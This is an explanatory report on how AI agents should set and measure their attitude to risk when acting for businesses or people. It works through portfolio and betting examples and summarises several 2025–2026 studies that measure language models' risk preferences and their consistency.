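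### An investment portfolio

Whether the business should accept that chance of a bad year depends on how risk-averse it is. Economists often measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which describes how quickly utility flattens as wealth grows. It is 0 for a risk-neutral decision-maker, 0.5 for square-root utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. Someone with a coefficient of 4 would give up about 2% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that raises or lowers it by 10%. If that person had no other money, the 1,000 independent gambles would be worth about 9,980 to them. The gambles in the good-or-bad market would be worth only about 8,200, barely more than the sure amount.

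With an investment portfolio, the agent also chooses how large the risk is. Suppose a risky fund earns 5 percentage points a year more than a safe account on average, and its returns have a standard deviation, or volatility, of 18%. For a principal with a risk aversion of 4, a standard formula gives the best share of the money to put in the fund:

excess return / (risk aversion × variance) = 0.05 / (4 × 0.18²) = 39%

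The cost of choosing some other share *w* comes from a related formula. The fund adds 0.05 × *w* to the average return, but the principal would pay about ½ × 4 × *w*² × 0.18² to be rid of the risk. The difference is the yearly gain in certainty equivalent, compared with leaving everything in the safe account. On a portfolio of $1 million, agents with different attitudes would produce these results for the same principal:

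| Agent's risk aversion | Share in the fund | Extra average return | Cost of the risk to the principal | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19% | $9,645 | $2,411 | $7,234 |
| 4 | 39% | $19,290 | $9,645 | $9,645 |
| 2 | 77% | $38,580 | $38,580 | $0 |
| 0, without borrowing | 100% | $50,000 | $64,800 | −$14,800 |

An agent that is twice as risk-averse as the principal loses a quarter of the benefit, while one that is half as risk-averse loses all of it. The losses differ because doubling the share invested in the fund doubles the extra return but quadruples the penalty for risk. The risk-neutral agent leaves this principal worse off than not investing in the fund at all. It also earns the highest average return in the table, so a principal who compared agents by average return would pick the worst one.

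As with the shop's orders, a 77% share may reflect the agent's forecast rather than its attitude to risk. An agent with a risk aversion of 4 would choose the same share if it expected an excess return of 10%.

### Bets that can end the business

Suppose a trading firm can repeatedly bet any share of its capital at even money, with a 60% chance of winning each time. Every dollar it stakes earns 20 cents on average, so an agent that maximises expected value stakes everything on every bet. The firm then has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of winning ten bets in a row, and otherwise it goes bankrupt. Its average capital after ten bets is still 6.2 times what it started with, because winning all ten multiplies its capital by 1,024.

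John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a different rule in 1956. It chooses the stake that makes capital grow fastest over a long series of bets, which is the same as maximising the average logarithm of capital. For even-money bets, the right stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

0.6 − 0.4 = 20% of current capital

For a firm that starts with 100, the results after 100 bets are:

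| Stake on each bet | Median capital | Average capital |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 749 | 5,050 |
| 40% | 78 | About 220,000 |
| 100% | 0 | About 8.3 billion |

The median column is more useful for a firm that can run the series only once. At a 40% stake, more than half of such firms end up with less than they started with, even though every bet was in their favour. As with the portfolio, betting half the best stake lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, and betting twice the best stake reduces it to zero.

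Kelly's rule assumes a risk aversion of 1, and a more cautious owner would stake less. With a risk aversion of 4, the best stake is about 5%. Whelan notes that various studies find logarithmic utility a good approximation to real behaviour. Whelan also notes that anyone more risk-averse than that would refuse every bet that could take their wealth close to zero, however unlikely that was. A company can't refuse every such bet, because almost anything it does carries some small risk of bankruptcy. It has to decide how large a risk it will accept, and that limit may matter more than its exact level of risk aversion.

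An agent may need to change its risk attitude as the firm's reserves change. The shop in the earlier ordering example has a 2% chance of losing more than 600 in a week if it orders 225 units. If the shop has only 600 in the bank, it could sensibly start with the safer order of 150 and move to 225 once a few ordinary weeks have built up its reserves.

Sometimes the safe option guarantees that a business will fail. Suppose a firm will fail unless it raises 30,000 by Friday, and it can take either a sure 10,000 or a 20% chance of 30,000. The gamble has an expected value of only 6,000, but only the gamble could save the firm. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a riskier option with a lower expected value on another person's behalf. The difficulty is finding a justification that the person could accept even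 if the gamble failed, which Hecht finds easier when all the options are bad.

### Whose attitude should count

The failing firm's owner may also like the gamble because the lenders bear the loss if it fails, which is a worse reason to take it. If the firm goes bankrupt with the 10,000 still in hand, the lenders can collect that money, so they would give an agent different instructions than the owner would.

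Owners and managers can disagree too. In a company with 1,000 branches, each manager might face the choice between 8 and the gamble once a year. A manager whose bonus depends on one branch may prefer the 8, but the owner receives the total and, if the results are independent, would rather have every branch gamble. If every manager sets the branch's agent to take the 8, the owner receives about 2,000 a year less than if every branch gambled.

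A company with many shareholders has a further reason to tolerate risk. Suppose a project earns $10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000. For a sole owner with wealth of $1 million and a risk aversion of 4, the risk costs ½ × 4 × 100,000² / 1,000,000 = $20,000, so the project isn't worth doing. If 100 such owners share it equally, the risk costs each of them only $2, or $200 in all, and the project is easily worth doing. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued from this in 1970 that governments should be nearly risk-neutral about public projects when the cost falls on many taxpayers. The argument holds only if each person's share is small and the project's results don't rise and fall with their other income. Samuelson had made the related point that an insurer's owners each bear less risk when more of them divide the possible losses, whereas insuring more ships increases those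 losses.

An adviser with many clients can't assume that the clients' risks cancel out. If the adviser's agent takes the 20-or-nothing gamble once for each of 1,000 clients, the clients receive about 10,000 in total, but about 500 of them get nothing. Each would get close to 10 if they had agreed to pool their winnings. Without that agreement, the agent should treat each client's choice as a single gamble, and a client who prefers the sure 8 should get it.

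*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) describes a similar conflict between the people who use agents and those who control many agents, such as developers and regulators. In one example, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers that reasonable. But across 100 independent cases, always making the risky choice saves 150 people on average, and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people whom the certain rescues would save. Thoma concludes that agents acting for individuals will sometimes need to be risk-averse, while a developer who considers all the choices together has good reason to make them risk-neutral.

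Each solution makes someone answer for choices that seemed wrong to them. Developers who copy cautious users may be blamed for worse overall results, while imposing risk neutrality makes users bear the results of gambles they would never have taken.

Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out three positions for cases where the decision-maker knows the other person's attitude:

- **Deferential:** they must adopt that person's attitude.
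- **Permissive:** they may use any reasonable attitude, including their own.
- **Required:** they must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever either of them prefers.

Deference seems the natural rule for an agent appointed to act for someone, since it respects that person's right to decide. The philosopher Luc Bovens defends people who choose more cautiously for others than the others would for themselves, because they would feel responsible for a bad result. This reason fits a human adviser better than software, although the manager who deployed the software may feel the same way. People's actual behaviour gives little guidance. A review of experiments by Polman and Wu, cited in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose. Sometimes they are more cautious for others,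 and sometimes bolder.

Whether to defer to a person's risk attitude depends largely on why they dislike risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with the saver's pension and wins, leaving the saver slightly better off than a safe investment would have. If the saver avoids risk only to end up with enough money, the bet did them no harm. If they also object to the risk itself, the bet harmed them even though it paid off. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* finds that the case for deference is strong if people care about the risk itself and doubtful if they don't. A cautious person might even want a representative who takes more risk than they would.

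The right risk attitude is usually simpler to work out for a company than for a person. A company has no feelings about risk to take into account, so its attitude should follow from its reserves, its debts and who owns it. A manager's discomfort with risk is a poor reason to change the agent's instructions unless it reflects something about the company's position that the calculation left out.

### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

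Clatterbuck and colleagues, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, describe two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer has fixed or tightly limited, and the user chooses among the available tools.

A proxy suits tasks where other people will treat the agent's choices as the user's own, such as arranging meetings or negotiating a deal. But it needs accurate information about the user's risk attitude, and it may copy choices that work against the user's aims. Somebody who always picks the safest investment will probably retire with much less money than they could have had. If they most fear a poor retirement, a good proxy has to decide whether to follow their caution about each investment or their caution about the final sum.

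A tool needs less information about its user, and users can compare its record with those of other tools. Clatterbuck and colleagues model such tools on pension plans. One menu of portfolios, from the broker Charles Schwab, gives hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio with 30% in stocks returned 8.1% a year, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive portfolio with 80% in stocks returned 10.0% a year, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. An investor with a risk aversion of 4 would choose the conservative portfolio. The experts who wrote the menu also limit how much risk a customer can take, because they leave out extreme choices such as holding only stocks.

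US rules require workplace pension plans to show returns over one, five and ten years beside a market benchmark. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest similar reports for AI agents. A travel agent designed to be cautious, for example, could come with figures for how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports. Buyers of a purchasing agent could ask how often it let stock run out, how much it wasted and how large its worst weekly loss was.

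Developers can also combine the two designs. They could let an agent copy its user but block reckless attitudes, or start it with a default that the user can partly adjust. They could also give it different attitudes for different subjects and stakes, which a business would often need. A business could make its agent nearly risk-neutral for routine inventory orders, use the owners' risk aversion for investments, and set a hard limit on any bet that could close the firm.

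### When nobody has said

An agent may have to choose before anyone tells it which risk attitude to use. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) proposed that someone choosing for a person whose risk attitude they don't know should assume the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a driver discovers that the back seatbelts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to set off. Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. On one version of this view, a person's possible futures have claims much like those of separate people, and the worst-off future gets extra weight.

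Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a client can also complain about gains they never had the chance to make. A planner who is too cautious lowers the client's chance of a large return, and only a risk-averse person would say that this matters less than an equal loss. They accept that most people are risk-averse, and cite lottery experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and only 6% to 15% were risk-seeking.

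The $1 million portfolio gives a way to compare the two errors. Suppose the agent knows only that the client's risk aversion is equally likely to be 2 or 8:

| The agent assumes a risk aversion of | Share in the fund | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19% | $6,631 |
| 5 | 31% | $7,716 |
| 2 | 77% | −$9,645 |

The best assumption is 5, halfway between the two. The most cautious assumption gives up only about $1,100 of that gain, while the boldest turns it into a loss. A cautious default therefore makes sense for this portfolio, but not for the 1,000 independent gambles, where it would cost the business a fifth of its average income.

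A default risk attitude also needn't be permanent. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, the agent could tell the user that the result had, say, a 20% chance and ask whether to keep making decisions like that. The user's answer reveals more about their attitude to risk than a rating of the outcome would, because they know the odds when they answer.

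## Measuring a model's risk attitude

A principal who has decided how much risk an agent should take still has to measure how much it actually takes. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, because a model that calls itself cautious may not choose cautiously. Researchers therefore give models risky choices and infer their risk attitudes from what they pick. A test may ask the model to choose between a gamble and each of a rising series of sure amounts, or it may use hundreds of choices between investments.

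### A choice list, worked through

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between the earlier gamble on 20 or nothing, which has an expected value of 10, and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15 in whole steps. The amounts were in a made-up game currency. They asked each of the eleven questions 50 times because a model's answer to the same question can vary. In the standard version, the model saw each question alone, so it could not aim for the middle of the list. Half the questions put the sure amount first and half put the gamble first.

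Suppose a model gives these answers (the figures are invented):

| Sure amount | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model took it, out of 50 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 29 | 43 | 48 | 50 each |
| Share | 2% | 6% | 24% | 58% | 86% | 96% | 100% |

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the model would take the sure option half the time. That point lies between 7 and 8, and a straight line between the two shares puts it at

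7 + (50 − 24) / (58 − 24) = 7.76

Mikaelson and colleagues instead fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve through all the shares, which uses more of the data. Here it also gives about 7.8, so the risk premium is (10 − 7.8) / 10 = 22%. The margin of error is about ±0.2 with 50 repetitions and would be about ±0.5 with ten.

A risk-neutral model scores 9.5 on this list, not 10, if it takes the sure amount when the two options are worth the same. It turns down every sure amount up to 9 and accepts 10 or more, so its share of sure choices jumps from 0% at 9 to 100% at 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between them. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat 9.5 as risk-neutral, and several of the newest models in their benchmark score almost exactly that. Treating 10 as risk-neutral would imply a 5% risk premium for a model with no risk aversion. A risk-neutral model that settled the tie by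 gambling would score 10.5 and look risk-seeking.

Smaller steps between the sure amounts reduce the problem. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a list for a 50% chance of $6 in which the sure amount rises in 25-cent steps between $1 and $3.50 and in larger steps outside that range. Another solution is to leave out the sure amount that equals the gamble's expected value. If the list offered 9.75 and 10.25 in place of 10, a risk-neutral model would score 10 however it settles ties.

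The range of sure amounts also matters. The square-root chooser from the earlier example has a certainty equivalent of 5, the lowest amount on this list. A more cautious model would take every sure amount, so the list would show only that its certainty equivalent was below 5.

Risk premiums from different gambles are hard to compare. A gamble that pays 9 or 11 with equal probability also averages 10, but its certainty equivalent can't sensibly fall below 9, so its premium can't exceed 10%. Mikaelson and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the certainty equivalent's position on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best), where 0.5 is risk-neutral. Our model's certainty equivalent of 7.8, in a gamble between 0 and 20, is at 0.39 on this scale. In the gamble between 9 and 11, the same position gives a certainty equivalent of 9.78 and a premium of only 2.2%.

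A much quicker method is to ask for the price outright. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) has a prompt that gives the model $100 and asks for the most it would pay to play a gamble, as a single number. That takes one question instead of 550. But the number may not match what the model would pick when offered the choice, and it doesn't show how firm the preference is. The choice list does, because a model that moves from 2% to 98% within one step has a much firmer switching point than one that takes five steps.

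### Reading a preference from one token

The choice list needs many answers because each answer shows only which option the model prefers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) presents a way to measure how strongly the model prefers it. Models were shown a menu of two investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter.

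Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, the model calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token at random from them. If only the letters A and B are possible, with logits *u*, the formula is

P(A) = e^(*u*A / *T*) / (e^(*u*A / *T*) + e^(*u*B / *T*))

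*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Suppose A has a logit of 2 and B has a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks A 73% of the time. At 0.5 it picks A 88% of the time, and at 2 it picks A 62% of the time. Close to zero it picks A almost always, so a single answer at that setting doesn't show whether the model strongly prefers A or is nearly indifferent.

Economists have used the softmax formula since the 1970s. In Daniel McFadden's random utility model, a person acts as if each option had a steady value plus a random amount that changes with each choice. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities exactly match softmax. The logits correspond to the steady values, and the temperature sets the size of the random amounts. Economists have to infer people's steady values from their choices, but they can read the logits of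 an open-weight model directly because its developer publishes the weights.

This match follows from the formula, so it would hold even if the logits were meaningless. Buchanan and Foster separately test whether the logits behave like preferences before they estimate anything.

To get from logits to a risk attitude, they assume that an investment with an expected return of μ% and a standard deviation of σ% is worth

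*V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

The parameter β measures risk aversion. It is zero for a chooser who looks only at the return and positive for one who dislikes risk. For example, if option A returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B returns 11% with a standard deviation of 30%, then A is worth 6 − 136β and B is worth 11 − 1,021β. B is better when β is below 5 / 885, or about 0.0056.

One choice therefore shows only whether a model's β is above or below 0.0056. Estimating β more precisely takes many menus with different trade-offs. For an open-weight model, Buchanan and Foster read the two logits on each of 680 menus and calculated how the gap between them changed with the difference in return and with the difference in μ² + σ². If an extra point of return widens the gap by 0.5, and an extra unit of μ² + σ² narrows it by 0.002, then β is 0.002 / 0.5 = 0.004. Because β is a ratio, it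 doesn't depend on how strongly the model's logits respond overall.

The logits of closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, usually aren't available, so the researchers showed each model 400 menus in both orders and asked 20 times per order, for a total of 16,000 answers per model. They then found the two slopes that made the observed answers most likely and calculated the same ratio.

Showing each menu in both orders makes it possible to remove any preference for the letter A or the first position. Suppose A's logit is 0.9 higher than B's, and still 0.3 higher after the two investments swap places. The preference between the investments then contributes (0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.3 to the original gap, and the preference for the letter A or the first position contributes (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, twice as much.

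### Twelve risk-averse models

Buchanan and Foster measured twelve models that answer without reasoning first, several of them small or about two years old. All twelve were risk-averse, and the highest β was nearly four times the lowest. In this table, B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size, and the last two columns give results from two of the consistency tests, where 1 is a perfect score:

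| Model | Risk aversion (β) | Treats identical investments alike | Ignores an inferior third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
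| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.644 |

According to the fitted formula, on the menu with the 6% and 11% returns, the top four models would choose the safer investment more often and the other eight would choose the riskier one more often. Gemma 4 would pick the riskier investment about 83% of the time, while Llama 3.1 (8B), despite having the second-highest β, would pick the safer one only 53% of the time.

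The label "risk-averse" can also be misleading. Multiplying β by 200 gives a rough equivalent of the coefficient of relative risk aversion used for the $1 million portfolio, and for these models the result is between about 0.6 and 2.3. If the models applied the same attitude to that portfolio, most would put all or nearly all of the money into the risky fund, which is far too much for a principal with a coefficient of 4.

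When Buchanan and Foster trained a model towards chosen values of β, their estimates came out very close to those values, which is evidence that the method measures what it should. But when Buchanan and Foster repeated the measurement on the seven open-weight models with two other versions of the prompt, some estimates changed a lot. Gemma 4's hardly changed (0.0044 to 0.0050). Ministral's fell from 0.011 to 0.004 with both new versions, which took it from the most risk-averse of the seven to fourth place each time. The estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, from strongly risk-averse to almost risk-neutral, when the prompt laid out the figures for the same investments compactly. The ranking in the table therefore depends partly on the prompt used.

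Letting models write an explanation before answering also changed the estimates. Among four small models, β fell by nearly half for two and rose by about a quarter for the other two. An agent that plans for several minutes before buying anything may therefore have a different risk attitude from the one estimated from its first token.

### Six tests of consistency

The estimates of β mean little if a model's choices contradict each other. Buchanan and Foster ran six tests, each based on a rule that economists expect a coherent chooser to follow. The models did well on four:

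- **Completeness:** the model should answer with one of the letters on offer. Ten of the twelve scored 0.96 or more. Llama 3.1 (70B) was the worst, at 0.758, with about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.
- **Monotonicity:** it should prefer an investment with a higher return and a lower risk. All twelve scored 1.
- **Continuity:** if one investment gradually improves from worse than another to better, the preference should switch somewhere along the way. All twelve scored 1.
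- **Transitivity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it should prefer X to Z. Scores ran from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1. Anyone trading with a model that fails could, in principle, charge it a little for each swap as it goes round in a circle.

The fifth test, reflexivity, offers the same investment as both A and B. A model unaffected by position should choose each half the time. Llama 3.1 (8B) had the best score, 0.836, with a split of about 58 to 42. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means they chose one letter at least 95% of the time.

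This does no harm when the investments are identical, but it matters when they are different but close. In a further check on the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position in both orders, so that position decided the choice. This happened in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one investment was plainly better, in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two investments were about equally good by the model's own measure. Measurements of risk attitude depend mostly on near-ties like these, so a tester who always listed the safe option first could mistake a preference for the first position for caution. Position could also affect purchases an agent makes for a user. Two offers that are nearly equal by the model's measure may be far from equal for the user, and the order in which a web page lists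 them could decide which one the agent buys.

The sixth test added a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. Nobody should want it, and adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, a rule economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. No model followed the rule fully, and scores ran from 0.122 to 0.920. A score of 0.5, about what both Claude models got, corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. For example, a model that had chosen A over B two times out of three might now choose it over B six times out of seven.

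Suppose an agent has narrowed its choice to two suppliers when a third quote arrives with a higher price and slower delivery than either. The agent would never accept this quote, but it could change which of the other two the agent picks. A seller who learned how such quotes affect a model's choices might send one on purpose. As a precaution, ordinary software can remove any offer that is worse than another on every criterion before the model sees the list.

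### Does the human pattern fit?

β describes a chooser who weighs return against risk in one steady way. People don't, and a model trained on human writing might have picked up their habits. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that they had received $1,000 and could choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Most took the sure $500. The same people then imagined that they had received $2,000 and had to choose between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most of them gambled. But both questions offer a sure $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 and $2,000. Prospect theory accounts for the switch by saying that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to accept it when they hope to escape a loss.

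*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) put this problem and fifteen others from classic experiments to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, and asked each one 100 times. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human pair of answers every time. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both cases, which is consistent.

Six of the sixteen problems were about preferences, and larger and newer models tended to answer these more as people do. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. The other ten problems were about beliefs, such as how much a small sample proves, and larger and newer models tended to answer these less as people do and more correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly right on all ten, and its predecessor on only two. A newer model might therefore forecast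 a shop's demand better than an older one, yet take risks more as a cautious shopkeeper would. Bini and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on human ratings, which rewards answers that people like.

Even the large models reproduced only parts of the human pattern. GPT-4 showed no loss aversion on the problem designed to detect it, and none of the four large models gave the typical human answer to the problem about distorted probabilities. Larger models gave fewer rational answers, but the increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant. These questions are also among the best known in psychology, so the training data probably included the expected answers.

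In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote new scenarios to avoid familiar questions. Each scenario offered three options with the same expected value, for example a sure gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points. One version described possible gains and the other losses to prevent. Five models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each version 25 times.

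The results varied widely with the scenario. In a championship game, the models chose the safest tactic 89% of the time when the score was level and the riskiest 86% of the time when their team was behind. They also took more risk when facing losses in two military crises. In a business merger, whether the models faced a gain or a loss made little difference, and none chose the riskiest option. The pattern reversed in a career change, where the models chose the safest option 87% of the time when facing a loss and only 42% of the time when facing a gain. Payne concludes that prospect theory often predicts what models do, but that the effect comes from the language of the scenario. The effect disappeared when GPT-4o and o3 were given the same choices in purely mathematical form.

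The championship result is by far the largest, but it is weaker evidence for prospect theory than its size suggests. In the losing version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who wants to win should take big risks then, just as the firm that needed 30,000 by Friday should take the gamble. Because the situation changed even though the stated numbers stayed the same, a sensible chooser with no human bias could also have switched. The career result is hard to explain this way, and it contradicts prospect theory.

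Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, set a stricter test by asking whether the theory's full formula could predict how often a model picks each option. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen's experiment with people in Vietnam, and asked about each pair 256 times. From the answers, they estimated how quickly the value of extra money declines, how much more losses count than gains, and how far the model distorts probabilities. They considered a fit reliable if its predicted choice shares were off by at most 20 percentage points on average and it beat random guessing by a set margin.

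Five models passed and two failed. The estimates for the value of money were fairly similar across the five, but those for loss aversion varied. People in the original experiment weighted losses about 2.6 times as heavily as gains. The figure was 4.0 for GPT-5 mini, 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.6 for Mistral 7B, so Mistral's choices gave less weight to losses than to gains. It was 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B, which the researchers regard as a sign of irregular choices rather than real indifference to losses.

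They then replaced the percentages with words. To keep the comparison fair, they first used a kind of choice list to find what probability each model attached to each expression, offering a prize with a stated probability against the same prize with, say, a "likely" chance. Estimates of how most models valued money stayed fairly steady with the new wording, but estimates of loss aversion and probability distortion changed much more. Larger models' estimates changed less but were still not stable. Some of the change may come from the matching, because the researchers had to use the nearest available pair of expressions, and the probabilities of a pair such as "highly likely" and "somewhat unlikely" rarely add up to exactly 100%. Still, many business forecasts use words like these, and a loss-aversion figure measured with exact percentages may not apply to them.

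Payne disagrees with Wang and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Payne asks whether models take more risk in a story about losses, which a model can do without following the rest of prospect theory. Wang and colleagues test whether the whole formula fits models' choices between bare lotteries, with no story to suggest how a person would behave. They also turned off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values, so their results describe quick answers. Payne let two models reason and found that calculating expected values had little to do with how strongly the story swayed a model. Together, the studies support the narrow claim that models can reproduce human habits when a scenario prompts them, but have no single underlying human-like attitude that a tester could measure once and rely on.

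The age of the models matters at least as much as the design. Bini and colleagues found a trend towards human-like preferences in models up to 2024, and Payne's models date from 2024 and 2025. In the November 2026 benchmark, however, many newer models mostly calculate the expected value and act on it, so extending the 2024 trend would have given the wrong prediction for most of them. To learn how a current model treats risk, a company should run a choice list on the exact version it plans to use, and fit prospect theory only if the answers show a pattern that a simpler formula does not capture.

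## Checking whether the attitude holds when the question changes

A choice list measures a model's attitude to risk on one kind of question. The measurement is useful only if it still applies when the agent faces choices with different wording, larger sums or other people's money. Two studies from 2026 tested this. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models the same few gambles in many forms, and Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer models on changes of wording, stakes, beneficiary and setting. Conversational models, which answer directly, changed their choices easily. Most of the newest models hardly changed theirs, apparently because they calculate the expected value and act on it. This makes them predictable, but they can miss considerations that aren't included in the calculation.

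### Stated odds and past results

Ge and colleagues built their questions from three pairs of gambles, which resemble classic psychology problems without copying them:

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses, which reverses the better option. Some questions stated the odds, while others instead listed what each option had paid in 20 or 100 past draws. With both orders of the options and three kinds of explanation, there were 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times. The researchers also collected choices on the same pairs from 360 people in the US. Six of the 20 models were intermediate training versions of others, so the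 group was less varied than 20 separate models would be.

For each question, the researchers correlated the share of answers that chose a given option with the choices of a risk-neutral chooser. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which work through a problem before answering, scored between 0.86 and 1. The frontier conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored below 0.5. Their answers didn't closely match human answers either, and the highest correlation was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

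People scored only 0.14 against the risk-neutral chooser, but the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. A low score also doesn't always mean a large loss. Choosing the worse option gives up about 1% of the expected value in the first pair and an eighth in the other two.

When past payoffs replaced the stated odds, every frontier model moved away from risk-neutral choices. The reasoning models changed moderately, with a more noticeable change in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the conversational models changed dramatically. Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models also changed a lot. The frontier conversational models were further from risk-neutral with 20 past results than with 100. People, in contrast, became more risk-neutral.

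The shop's ordering agent works from sales records rather than stated odds. A company that tests such an agent only with stated odds may measure an attitude that the agent won't show when it places real orders.

Some of the change is unavoidable because a record is only a sample. In the second pair, 20 draws of the gamble average less than 3,500 about 9% of the time, and a chooser who trusted the record would then take the sure amount. In the first pair, a chooser who relied on 20 draws of each option would pick the better one only about 54% of the time. A tester who uses real records should therefore work out which option looks better in those records before calling an agent's choice a mistake.

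### Gains, losses and the order of the options

The conversational models' choices also depended heavily on which option came first, while the reasoning models' choices barely did. The framing result is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues tested whether a model reversed its choice when gains became losses, as a risk-neutral chooser would. By this measure, conversational models were more sensitive to framing than people.

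But someone who takes the sure 3,500 in the second pair and also accepts a sure loss of 3,500 to avoid a probable loss of 5,000 gets the lowest possible score, despite being consistently cautious. The classic human pattern of taking the sure gain but gambling on the loss gets the highest possible score. The measure therefore can't show that people resist framing, and a model's low score may partly reflect consistent caution.

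Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, changed only the wording of the outcomes. In one of their scenarios, a reserve fund of $600,000 is at risk. The safe option either "preserves $200,000" or "loses $400,000", which describe the same outcome, and the risky option keeps everything or nothing. Across four such scenarios, all six models chose the safe option less often when the wording described losses, with drops ranging from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time with gain wording and 38% of the time with loss wording.

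Letting the models read up to four short notes about the options, such as their cost and timing, cut GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4. GPT-4o mini's gap grew from 60 to 66. Most of the notes counted against the risky option, so they gave the models an extra reason to choose the safe one however the question was worded.

Advice can shift in the same way. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested whether recommendations in high-stakes situations changed when the same probability was stated as a gain or as a loss. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, the type of recommendation changed in about a third of matched sets of questions, mostly to or from "uncertain".

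Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models, all fairly old, and required them to answer with a single letter, so the large gaps apply to quick answers. The newest models may well do better, but Mikaelson and colleagues' rewordings can't confirm this because they never describe a gain as a loss.

### Explanations and training to reason

A company may want its agent to explain its decisions, for its records at least, but asking for an explanation can change the decision. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to risk-neutral choices. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement, perhaps because conversational models wrote more without calculating any better. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from risk neutrality with either kind of explanation, and more than half of the reasoning models hardly changed.

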